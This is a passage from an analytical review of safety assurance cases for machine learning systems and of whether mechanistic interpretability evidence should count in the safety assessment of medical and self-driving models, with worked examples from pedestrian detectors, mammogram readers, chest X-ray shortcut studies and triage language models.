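Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has fewer elements, which the shorter case given earlier for the detector already used. The three goals become claims, the solutions become evidence, and arguments link them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, limit these arguments to five types found in real safety cases:

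- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for example by turning "safe" into a miss rate.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, such as a test camera and the camera in the car.
- Calculation works out a value.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a result to the claim it supports.

Each argument also has a side claim, which states why the step is valid. In the example, the side claim would be the GSN justification, and it is false because the detector could report a pedestrian on time but place them on the pavement when they are in the road. A reviewer can spot this gap because the engineers had to write the justification down, and adding a goal about position would close it.

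### AMLAS, stage by stage

Few teams have written such a tree for a neural network. AMLAS, the University of York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, therefore provides a GSN pattern for each of six development stages. A pattern is an argument with blanks for the details of a particular system.

| Stage | What goes in | Claim that comes out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned component | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it | The arguments from the later stages |
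| Requirements | The requirements assigned to the component | The requirements for the model capture those for the component | Expert review or simulation |
| Data | The requirements for the model | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
| Learning | The requirements, development data and internal test data | The developers trained a suitable model in a suitable way | Development log and internal test results |
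| Verification | The trained model and data that its developers have not used | The model meets each requirement on new inputs | Test results and, where possible, proofs |
| Deployment | The verified model, the system description and the hardware specification | The component still meets its requirements inside the whole system | Hardware checks, integration tests and monitoring plans |

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through the stages for an example stop-sign detector.

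In the scoping stage, the engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparing the car with a careful driver. They then allow for how many signs the car meets and how many images it takes of each. This gives three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

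**Requirements.** The engineers translate all three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which combines misses, false alarms and the accuracy of the detector's boxes. The score must be at least 0.90, even in rain, fog or glare, or when signs are damaged or partly hidden. But a detector that found 90% of the signs, with perfect boxes and no false alarms, would score 0.90 and still miss twice as many signs as the first requirement allows. Developers therefore need to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements, as Paterson and colleagues ask them to do.

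The data should cover every combination of the listed conditions that can realistically occur, out of up to 1,728. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. The team also has too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones.

**Learning.** The developers start from a network trained for an autonomous truck, record their reasons, and train many candidates. Several meet the requirements, so the developers choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms.

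During verification, independent testers use deliberately difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. They also increase the fog until the detector's score falls below the required level. In the illustration, this happens at a fog strength of 0.5, which is acceptable only if the car will not encounter thicker fog in normal use.

The car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the network's weights less precisely. Results for the original network may not apply to this version, so the testers repeat the verification tests on the car's computer.

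AMLAS has also had some use in healthcare. Paterson and colleagues describe how Festor and colleagues applied it to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses for treating sepsis. Defining the scope and requirements was a significant challenge because sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe and how the model might lead to them. They turned the results into requirements, including some for the model's training.

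Another system, which helps diagnose prostate cancer, was already in clinical use when a new hazard emerged. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. This would count as a success if only correct diagnoses were measured, but a doctor who relied on the marked image might underestimate the extent of the disease. The discovery led the team to reconsider its original hazard analysis.

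These studies show that teams can apply AMLAS, but not that the resulting systems are safer. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how to set precise safety metrics or justify requirements for data. AMLAS also assumes that the requirements for the whole system are correct, so teams need to use it within a wider safety process.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for doubts

An engineer can complete every AMLAS pattern and still include only favourable evidence. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. They propose making the search for doubts part of the assurance case, a remedy they first set out in the manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020).

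They want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the main claim must be true. They also want the conclusion to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change it. Suppose all 30,000 test encounters took place in summer. Learning that the detector often misses people in winter coats would overturn the conclusion, so the case was not indefeasible, even though every statement in it was true.

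Engineers look for such problems by writing defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim if they were true. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a trial in which the detector missed several children. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as a test set without wheelchair users. Engineers have to refute each defeater with its own argument and evidence, or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters can stay in the case so later reviewers can see which doubts the team has considered.

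Assurance 2.0 also asks how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

where E is the evidence and C is the claim. Suppose a detector misses either one pedestrian in 100,000, which is acceptable, or one in 5,000, which is not. A run of 1,000 independent encounters without a miss has a probability of 99% for the good detector and 82% for the bad one. The ratio inside the logarithm is only 1.2, so the test hardly helps to tell them apart. With 30,000 encounters the probabilities are 74% and 0.25%, and the ratio is about 300. Both results are "consistent with" a safe detector, but only the longer test is strong evidence for one.

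Indefeasibility is a very demanding standard for a learned component because nobody can list everything that might make it fail. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that black-box tests of such components give very low confidence, so they prefer simpler guards.

### A case for Wayve's self-driving system

In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a system from Wayve, a British company that employs one of them. Wayve's system uses a single neural network for the whole driving task, so engineers cannot divide the safety argument between separate perception and braking software.

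The researchers divided it by stages of work instead. They split development into requirements, testing and the period after release, then split these into 15 smaller stages. For each smaller stage, they asked about the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation, and whether someone had checked each of these. This made at least 150 parts, which they recorded in 15 spreadsheets.

They published extracts from three of the spreadsheets. One covers the documents produced while setting requirements, another covers the people who test the system, and the third covers the methods used to monitor and update it after release. For example, the evidence that a test manager is suitable is a résumé, backed by a report on a check of the manager's qualifications and experience.

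Such a framework could help a company notice that nobody is responsible for a task. However, the published extracts contain little information about how safely the car drives, with no crash rates or driving test results. They also list no defeaters, the most distinctive part of Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence. The study shows how large a case for a self-driving car can become, but it does not test whether Assurance 2.0 finds dangers that other methods miss.

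### How doubt adds up

Even a case without an obvious weak point can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose the argument for the pedestrian detector depends on ten claims, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. These percentages describe the reviewer's belief, whereas a miss rate of one in 10,000 describes the detector. If the ten claims are independent, the reviewer's confidence that all of them are true should be

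0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To be 95% confident in the whole set, the reviewer would need about 99.5% confidence in each claim.

The figure of 60% depends on the claims being independent. The formulas in Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the possible range:

| How the doubts are related | Confidence that all ten claims are true |
|---|---|
| At most one claim can be false | 50% |
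| The claims are independent | 60% |
| Either all the claims are true or all are false | 95% |

The 60% figure can be too pessimistic when claims share a source of doubt. If several claims depend on the same labelled images, they may all be false because of the same labelling mistake, and the reviewer should count that doubt only once. When two problems cannot both occur, the doubts about them add up in full. For example, a camera's distance estimates cannot be both too long and too short on average.

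Assuming independence can also make a reviewer overconfident when several pieces of evidence support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software that should contain no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. If the analysis would miss everything that testing misses, confidence stays at 95%. Simulation and road tests of a pedestrian detector might miss the same failures if the same team chose the scenarios for both.

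Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidence levels through the whole argument, but they no longer recommend it for general use. The result for the top claim was always very low and hardly depended on the argument's content. They now choose the calculation according to why a claim has several parts. When the parts cover different hazards, they take an average weighted by risk. In their example, three parts with weights of 60%, 30% and 10% have confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 80%, which gives an average of 90.5%.

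That average reasonably measures how much of the total risk the evidence covers. But a fleet will eventually meet all three kinds of situation, and if the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 68%. A reviewer who saw only the 90.5% might overlook the weakest part of the argument.

Other researchers, including Graydon and Holloway, doubt that such numbers are useful, because the numbers may look more precise than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that numerical risk estimates misled managers before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, but reply that words can mislead too, as when officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently. They still put logic and the search for defeaters first, and use the numbers mainly to compare parts of an argument and decide where more evidence is worth the effort.

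Reviewers can also count defeaters, which are doubts about the assurance case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that engineers have resolved nine of ten defeaters. The count avoids invented percentages but does not show whether the remaining doubt is trivial or fatal.

### Objections to assurance cases

Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) reports her alternative, which is to look for ways the system can become unsafe. Assurance 2.0 largely accepts this criticism. Besides using defeaters, it encourages counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe.

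This is only a partial answer if the developers write their own defeaters, because they may overlook the same dangers they left out of the requirements, such as pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk in the Uber case. Outside reviewers with different experience and no stake in the release date would probably improve the list of defeaters more than a better notation would.

Another objection is that assurance cases can become paperwork. Leveson argues in a 2020 paper, summarised by Chen and colleagues, that GSN concerns the structure of an argument and gives little guidance on whether its content is true. Engineers sometimes draw the tree to document decisions they have already made. The usual reply is to build the case during development, as AMLAS requires, when a failed claim can still change the design. That helps only if managers will delay a release when the argument fails.

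The hardest criticism to answer is that there is little evidence that assurance cases reduce accidents. Paterson and colleagues point to their use in aerospace, rail, defence and nuclear power, and describe their inclusion in standards as a success, but wide use does not show that they prevent accidents. These industries also have strict regulation, experienced staff and long testing programmes, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the assurance case. Because serious accidents are rare, comparing companies with and without assurance cases would also need many years of data.

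A more modest defence is that a written case makes mistakes easier to find. We can see the problem with the stop-sign score because Paterson and colleagues set out the original requirement, the score and the link between them. If a developer had reported only "a mean average precision of 0.90", nobody outside the company could have seen that the score fell short of the safety requirement.

### Where AI assurance might go wrong

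Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways AI assurance can fail. It may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the right ones, or communicate its conclusions badly. They were writing mainly about the most advanced general-purpose models, but all three failures could affect cars and medical devices.

Aviation shows why the choice of risks matters. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify its software against its requirements. They trace the accidents to flawed requirements. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the developers had not dealt properly with the danger of a single faulty sensor. A common cause of such gaps is defining the system too narrowly. An assurance case for mammogram-reading software that leaves out the radiologist would not account for cancers that radiologists overlook because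 they rely on the AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI evaluation lacks theories connecting what testers measure to what people need to know. A tester can count the pedestrians that a detector finds in a set of images, but needs such a theory to infer how well the detector will work on the streets next winter. Mechanistic evidence might help build such a theory.

They also prefer arguments that the design rules out a danger to estimates that the danger is unlikely. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material, and this is more convincing than a low estimated probability of such an explosion. Similarly, a fixed limit on the dose that a sepsis model can recommend is more convincing than test results in which the model rarely recommended large dose changes.

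To improve communication, they propose a short statement telling users why the evaluators consider the system safe and under what conditions. A hospital would need to know which X-ray machines the evidence covers and how closely radiologists should check the results, and few hospitals would look for this in an assurance case with hundreds of parts.

### Cases that change with the system

A conventional assurance case covers one version of a system under stated conditions, but learned components and their surroundings keep changing. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add that some applications depend on models that another company may update without notice. Researchers are therefore developing cases that people or software can update throughout a system's life.

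*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions that evidence depends on. The case for the pedestrian detector assumes that the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If worn tyres reduced this to 5, reporting a pedestrian at 25 metres would be too late, as it would be on a wet road. The record of detections would still be accurate, but it would no longer support the main claim. Engineers could use the link to find which argument to revise.

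Some checking can happen while the system runs. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes how SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system mentioned earlier, combines a GSN case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. When the monitor finds one, it can prevent an unreliable result from affecting the brakes. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors typically report only whether a system has broken a limit, without estimating how likely a failure has become. The system's current conditions may also be hard to classify, for example when it is unclear whether light rain counts as rain.

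*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Kelly, 2026) addresses the need to update confidence during operation. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, so it can distinguish a claim with equally strong evidence for and against it from one that nobody has tested. A single figure of 50% might describe both.

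Operating data can still make a system look safer than it is. If a detector misses a pedestrian who steps out of the way in time, the car may record nothing unusual. A thousand uneventful hours should raise confidence only if another sensor or a human reviewer would have noticed such misses.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes automating more of the process. Software would record each safety result in a standard form, with a digital fingerprint of the exact model that produced it. It would then combine the results and block any release that violated a set policy. Zhao demonstrated a prototype on a system that retrieves documents and generates text, not on a vehicle or medical device.

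The rules for combining results need as much scrutiny as the results. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and a rule described as conservative gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. If the pair succeeds only when both models are right, its true score could be as low as 0.4, because the models may fail on different inputs. An automatic check using that rule could approve a system that should fail.

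Automation is also better at updating evidence than at finding missing claims. Software could have recalculated the prostate system's accuracy after every update, but it would not have revealed the danger of marking too little tissue unless someone had already programmed it to measure the marked area.

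## Whether mechanistic evidence should count in medicine and driving

Evidence about a network's internal computations belongs in an assurance case only if it helps resolve a doubt about safety. For example, it would help a reviewer to learn that the cancer scores of a model that reads mammograms depend on text that one hospital prints on its images, because the model could then fail at every hospital that prints something else. Learning that the model contains a feature for sharp edges would not help much.

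Developers could use such evidence to support three claims:

| Claim | Mammogram reader | Pedestrian detector | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the right evidence | The score depends on breast tissue, not on a hospital's marker | The detector responds to people, not to the stripes of a crossing | Removing the marker or the stripes changes the output |
| The model has no hidden dependence on a protected trait | The score does not depend on ethnicity as such | Detection does not depend on skin colour | Changing only the trait changes the output |
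| A known fault is gone | The retrained reader no longer uses the marker | The retrained detector finds people away from crossings | The old dependence survives elsewhere in the network |

Each claim concerns what the model relies on, which may differ from what it represents. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) illustrate this distinction in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* with a program that screens job applications, which may represent an applicant's gender without using it to set the score. Similarly, a model that reads mammograms could have a feature for corner text and still give the same score whatever the text is. Testing these claims therefore requires intervening on the image or the network, because a probe alone is not enough.

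### An assurance-case pattern for interpretability

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, published a GSN pattern for arguments of this sort. Its top goal is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Developers support it by arguing for three things:

- Right method: the method gives the type of explanation they need, and the explanation is faithful to how the model works.
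- Right context: the explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the right setting.
- Right format: those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli's worked example is a Google DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians can compare the map with the scan, and Ward and Habli count this as a faithful view of the system's logic even though nobody has interpreted either network. The comparison would let a clinician notice a badly drawn map, but it does not show how the second network uses a correct one.

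Mechanistic evidence would fit under "right method", as part of the faithfulness argument. Ward and Habli cite work showing that explanations can closely match a model's outputs and still mislead people, partly because they do not capture cause and effect. An intervention inside the network addresses that problem directly. The pattern also requires developers to state who the explanation is for. A circuit diagram could help an engineer or a reviewer before release, but a radiologist working through a day's mammograms could hardly use one.

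The pattern's top goal is interpretability, not safety, so developers still have to connect it to a hazard. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) likewise concludes that explanations are valuable in a safety argument but cannot assure safety alone. In AMLAS, mechanistic evidence fits most naturally in the verification stage, alongside test results and proofs.

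### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

The best-documented reason to look inside a medical model is shortcut learning, in which a network learns a pattern that predicts the label in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) cites the two standard cases. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found shortcuts in models that detect pneumonia, and in 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 classifiers had learned features of how hospitals took the images. Such a model does well on new images from the same hospitals, so the problem does not show up in ordinary test scores.

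Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for the part of a network that reads the text printed on X-rays. The network was a vision transformer that divides an image into 196 patches and uses 144 "attention heads" to select which patches to take information from. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre of the image, where the lungs are. When the researchers painted over the corner text with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others.

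They then disabled the head in a chest-diagnosis network of the same type. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head had favoured the corner, and for 5.2% of the rest. When they disabled two more suspect heads, the diagnosis changed for 9.8% and 11.7% respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many parts of the network carry the text, so removing a few has no specific effect, and that testing outputs cannot detect the shortcut.

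The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the diagnoses do not depend on the text. The researchers found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, which had no opportunity to learn that a hospital's code predicts disease. After painting over the text, they measured where the head attended, but not whether the diagnosis changed. Measuring the diagnosis too would be an output test, and would show directly whether the classifier relies on the text. They did establish that the network represents corner text. Further training on X-rays did not remove the behaviour, which appeared in 61.5% of images before and 62.5% afterwards, but that training used only 200 images.

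### Removing a shortcut during training

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire went further and tried to remove a shortcut. Their example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. The drain is visible on an X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. It would then miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

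The researchers made the shortcut as tempting as possible. In their 1,152 training images, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did. An existing network turned each X-ray into a list of 768 numbers, z, and they trained only a final layer, which calculates a score w·z. Let v be the direction in which z typically moves when a drain is present. A step of length t in that direction changes the score by t(w·v), so one way to discourage reliance on the drain is to minimise

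task error + λ(w·v)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If w·v is zero, the network can still represent the drain, but moving along v no longer affects the score.

To find v, they first used images labeled for drains, then tried to find it without those labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activity, kept the 120 features that best separated patients with and without a pneumothorax, and asked an AI model to rate how likely each was to mark something other than the disease. The AI model picked out features for drains, but also for heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. A developer might not have thought to test for the last three.

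The test set had 25 patients for each combination of disease and drain, and the researchers reported accuracy for the combination with the lowest accuracy. Ordinary training achieved 33.3%. Training the same layer on data in which drains and disease were uncorrelated achieved 56.0%, and several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded that.

So the method worked about as well as better data would have. But the classifier is still too inaccurate to use in a clinic. Its score of 56% (14 correct out of 25) is barely above the 50% expected from guessing and is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 76%. The search for shortcuts also relied on 600 extra images that the researchers had balanced so that drains and disease did not coincide. A developer with such images could train on them or use them to expose the shortcut in an ordinary test.

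The same paper shows why a claim that a fault is gone needs careful checking. In another experiment, a network classified birds as land or water species from pictures whose backgrounds revealed the answer. The researchers applied an erasure method that makes a layer's average activity the same for both backgrounds. A new linear probe for the background at that layer then scored an AUC of 0.59, little better than guessing. But a more flexible probe still scored above 0.98, because the background information remained in a form the linear probe could not detect. Two layers later, even linear probes could read the background again.

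When the researchers instead penalised one fixed direction, training moved the background information to a different direction. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps largely solved this, and accuracy for the worst group rose from about 85% to 95%. So a developer's report that a probe no longer finds the hospital marker does not show that the marker is gone. New probes of several kinds would be better evidence, and the best evidence would be that scores stay the same whether or not the marker is in the image.

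*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) also uses interpretability to detect and reduce such behaviour in medical models.

### Driving models

There is much less work of this kind on driving. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its data and code with those of only three earlier studies.

For driving models, the equivalent of the hospital marker is the car's recent motion. A car that has been slowing down usually keeps slowing down, so a model can often predict a human driver's path from recent motion without using the camera. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that information about the car's own state is enough for high scores on benchmarks that replay recorded drives. A model with this shortcut might continue towards a pedestrian at a steady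 speed because it had already been travelling at that speed.

Gagvani and colleagues built a planner that takes one camera image, a route instruction and four seconds of past motion, and used sparse autoencoders to extract features from its internal activity. To separate the effects of these inputs, they combined 9,000 images with different instructions and motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 19%. The remaining two-thirds came from the instruction and past motion. The planner therefore uses the camera, but these percentages don't measure how much the image affects its driving decisions.

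They next edited the images by turning green lights red and adding stop signs or pedestrians, and noted which features responded. Then they amplified each of those features and measured how much the planner braked. If a feature that responds to pedestrians helps to cause braking, the effects of the edit and the amplification should agree. The two effects had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.17, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other. An engineer could not infer from these results that a feature labelled "pedestrian" makes the car brake.

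Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, identified internal concepts associated with driving errors and suppressed them without retraining the model. This improved benchmark scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. Tao and colleagues prevented simulated collisions in a similar way, but only in two selected scenes, both from the data they had used to fit their analysis.

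These experiments used research models. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that they never let the planner's decisions affect what the camera saw next, so an intervention that improves one decision could still make the car drive worse over the following seconds. None of the three studies shows that a driving model relied on a shortcut and then stopped after a repair. Engineers could test the pedestrian detector more simply by editing the crossing out of a few thousand images and counting how many pedestrians the detector no longer finds.

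### Trying to correct missed emergencies

A model's internal activity may contain information that its answers do not reflect, which engineers might use to correct those answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on medical triage, deciding which patients need urgent help.

The study used 400 short cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as a drug interaction or a child's overdose. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages about patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged each case. Two language models then read the cases and recommended what to do. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general model with about 7 billion parameters, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms for 40 of the 256 harmless cases. Steerling-8B, which passes its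 calculations through 33,732 named concepts that people can adjust, detected 51 hazards (35%).

The researchers trained linear probes on Qwen's internal activity, and the best one separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. They describe the difference between this figure and the 45% as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

They tried four ways to close the gap:

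1. In Steerling, they set the concepts most associated with each type of hazard to chosen values.
2. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and amplified the 20 features most associated with hazards.
3. They traced how Qwen's prediction of words such as "emergency" developed from layer to layer, and shifted its activity at the layer where detected and missed hazards differed most.
4. At the layer with the best probe, they added the average difference between detected and missed hazards to the model's activity.

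The table gives the best result for each method. The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written cases.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts, for comparison (Steerling) | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shift at the layer with the largest difference (Qwen) | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
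| Shift at the layer with the best probe (Qwen) | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Adjusting the hazard concepts did no better than adjusting random ones. Oddly, the best setting switched the hazard concepts off, which suggests that any disturbance changed some answers. The last method helped most and would raise detected hazards from 65 to 80 of 144, leaving 44% undetected. Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably turn an understanding of a model into corrections of its errors.

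That conclusion may be right, but several weaknesses in the experiment make it less certain. One is that the size of the gap has no clear meaning, because it is the difference between an AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks cases across all thresholds, and a 45% detection rate at one threshold. The probe's accuracy allows a fairer comparison. It classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly, so even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, it detected 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90%.

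The 45% is also too low. A program decided whether the model had recognised a hazard by searching its answer for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it missed advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose to 73%. The fair gap is at least 17 points, which is still substantial but much smaller than 53.

This also affects the steering results. With the better list, Qwen missed 39 hazards instead of 79, so about half of the errors the researchers were trying to correct were probably scoring errors. Some of the "corrections" may just have changed the model's wording.

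The probe may have used a shortcut too. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from the physician-written cases, while most harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that labelled every physician-written case a hazard would have an AUROC of 0.83 without using any medical information. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer examined, before the model had done most of its processing, so much of what it detected may have been vocabulary and style.

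Other weaknesses could make steering look either worse or better than it is. The researchers trained the sparse autoencoder on only the 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at a time, which is not very sparse. Steering its features had exactly zero effect, even when the features were random. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the intervention could also have barely altered the model. For the most successful method, they calculated the shift from the same cases they tested it on. Their steering results also cover only hazards. A model that recommends urgent care more often will catch more emergencies, but it may also send more healthy people to hospital.

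Finally, both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers changed the models' activity while they ran but left their weights alone. Fel and colleagues' results with X-rays suggest that changing what a model relies on during training may work better. Basu and colleagues suggest also using their probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. This would avoid having to steer the model, but developers would have to test the monitor on cases from a single source, because otherwise it might only detect who wrote the message.

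### Dependence on a protected trait

Basu and colleagues also gave Steerling the physician-written cases with the patient described as White, Black or Hispanic. Hundreds of the model's concepts responded differently by race. Its accuracy was 53%, 54% and 47% for the three groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model represents race, but the experiment did not show that its decisions depend on race.

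The experiment doesn't rule that out either, because the model detected 64 of 132 hazards in patients described as Black and 49 in those described as Hispanic. If the cases were otherwise identical, comparing the answers case by case could reveal an effect too small to detect from the totals, without requiring access to the model's internals.

For mammograms, an internal test might add more, because nobody can change a woman's ethnicity in an image and keep everything else the same. Researchers could instead find the direction in the network's activity associated with ethnicity, shift the activity along it and see whether the cancer score changes. The result would be hard to interpret if the same direction also reflected breast density, which is a legitimate reason for a different score. If the score did not change, the network might still use the trait in another form, as happened with the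 backgrounds in the bird pictures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unanswered the question of whether anyone can verify that a specific harmful mechanism is absent.

Finding the direction also requires images labelled with ethnicity. A developer who has those labels can measure sensitivity for each group, which is closer to what patients need to know.

### Should a regulator require mechanistic evidence?

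*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that testing a model's behaviour cannot provide the safety guarantees regulators want. It sets eight requirements for auditing the model's internals. Experts in the field must define the safety properties, and technical auditors must find the relevant circuits and confirm what they do. The auditors then explain their findings in the experts' terms and estimate how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. If someone corrects the model, the auditors check that the correction lasts and has no side effects.

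The paper acknowledges that current methods do not meet two of the eight requirements. They cannot automatically find circuits in large models or faithfully translate the findings into concepts such as "tumour" with measured coverage.

By contrast, *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that mechanistic evidence is useful but should not decide whether a system may be used. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how a surgeon's brain works, and rely on examinations, supervision, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues want regulators to approve AI in a similar way, one use at a time, because a model that is good at one task may be bad at a closely related one.

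They propose six conditions. The table gives their ratings of existing regulation in two fields and an example of what each condition could mean for the mammogram reader.

| Condition | Medicine | Autonomous systems | Mammogram reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use stays within the approved domain | High | Medium | Images come from listed machines and women without symptoms |
| Someone can check the outputs | High | Medium | A trial compares interval cancers with standard reading |
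| Monitoring after release | Low | High | Clinics track recalls and cancers found |
| A named party is accountable | High | Medium | The manufacturer and clinic have defined duties |
| Affected people can contest a decision | Medium | Low | A woman can ask for a reading without AI |
| Authorities can withdraw the system | Medium | Medium | Clinics stop using the reader if results cross a set limit |

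A strong result on one condition cannot make up for failing another. If vᵢ is 1 when a condition is met and 0 when it is not, the overall result is the minimum of the six values, so a single zero blocks approval. A developer therefore cannot use excellent test scores to excuse a lack of monitoring. The paper's ratings have three levels, but its formula allows only two, so it is unclear whether "medium" would pass. The conditions also do not specify how accurate a device must be, so regulators would have to decide that separately.

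The surgeon analogy also has limits. A shortcut in a mammogram reader affects every clinic that uses the same version, while a surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients. Konrad and colleagues also cite the 53-point gap from the triage study as evidence that understanding a model does not give control over it. The gap is weaker evidence than they suggest, but their argument does not depend on it.

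*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, takes an intermediate view. It proposes a two- to three-year pilot in which outside evaluators add narrow, reproducible mechanistic evidence to their reports, with each piece tied to a particular claim. It treats the usefulness of this evidence as a hypothesis to test.

### Both approaches applied to the mammogram reader

Konrad and colleagues' conditions can be met now, but they are slow to reveal a failure. The Swedish trial provides the main outside check for one reader in one setting, and the other conditions are organisational. Suppose an AI reader with 90% sensitivity has learned to use a marker that one hospital prints on its images, and its sensitivity falls to 70% at a clinic without the marker. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, it would flag 42 cancers instead of 54. Even if nothing were wrong, the count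 would be 42 or lower about 5% of the time, so the clinic might not react. The interval cancers that could confirm the problem would appear gradually until the next screening round, and by then the software would have missed 12 more cancers than it would have at 90% sensitivity.

A mechanistic audit might catch the problem before release. Radiologists would state that the score should depend on breast tissue and not on text, borders or the type of machine. Auditors would then look for the parts of the network that respond to each. Even if they could explain 85% of the variation in the reader's scores in terms that a radiologist accepts, the marker's effect could be in the other 15%, which is why the unmet coverage requirement matters so much. The audit would also not close the specification gap.

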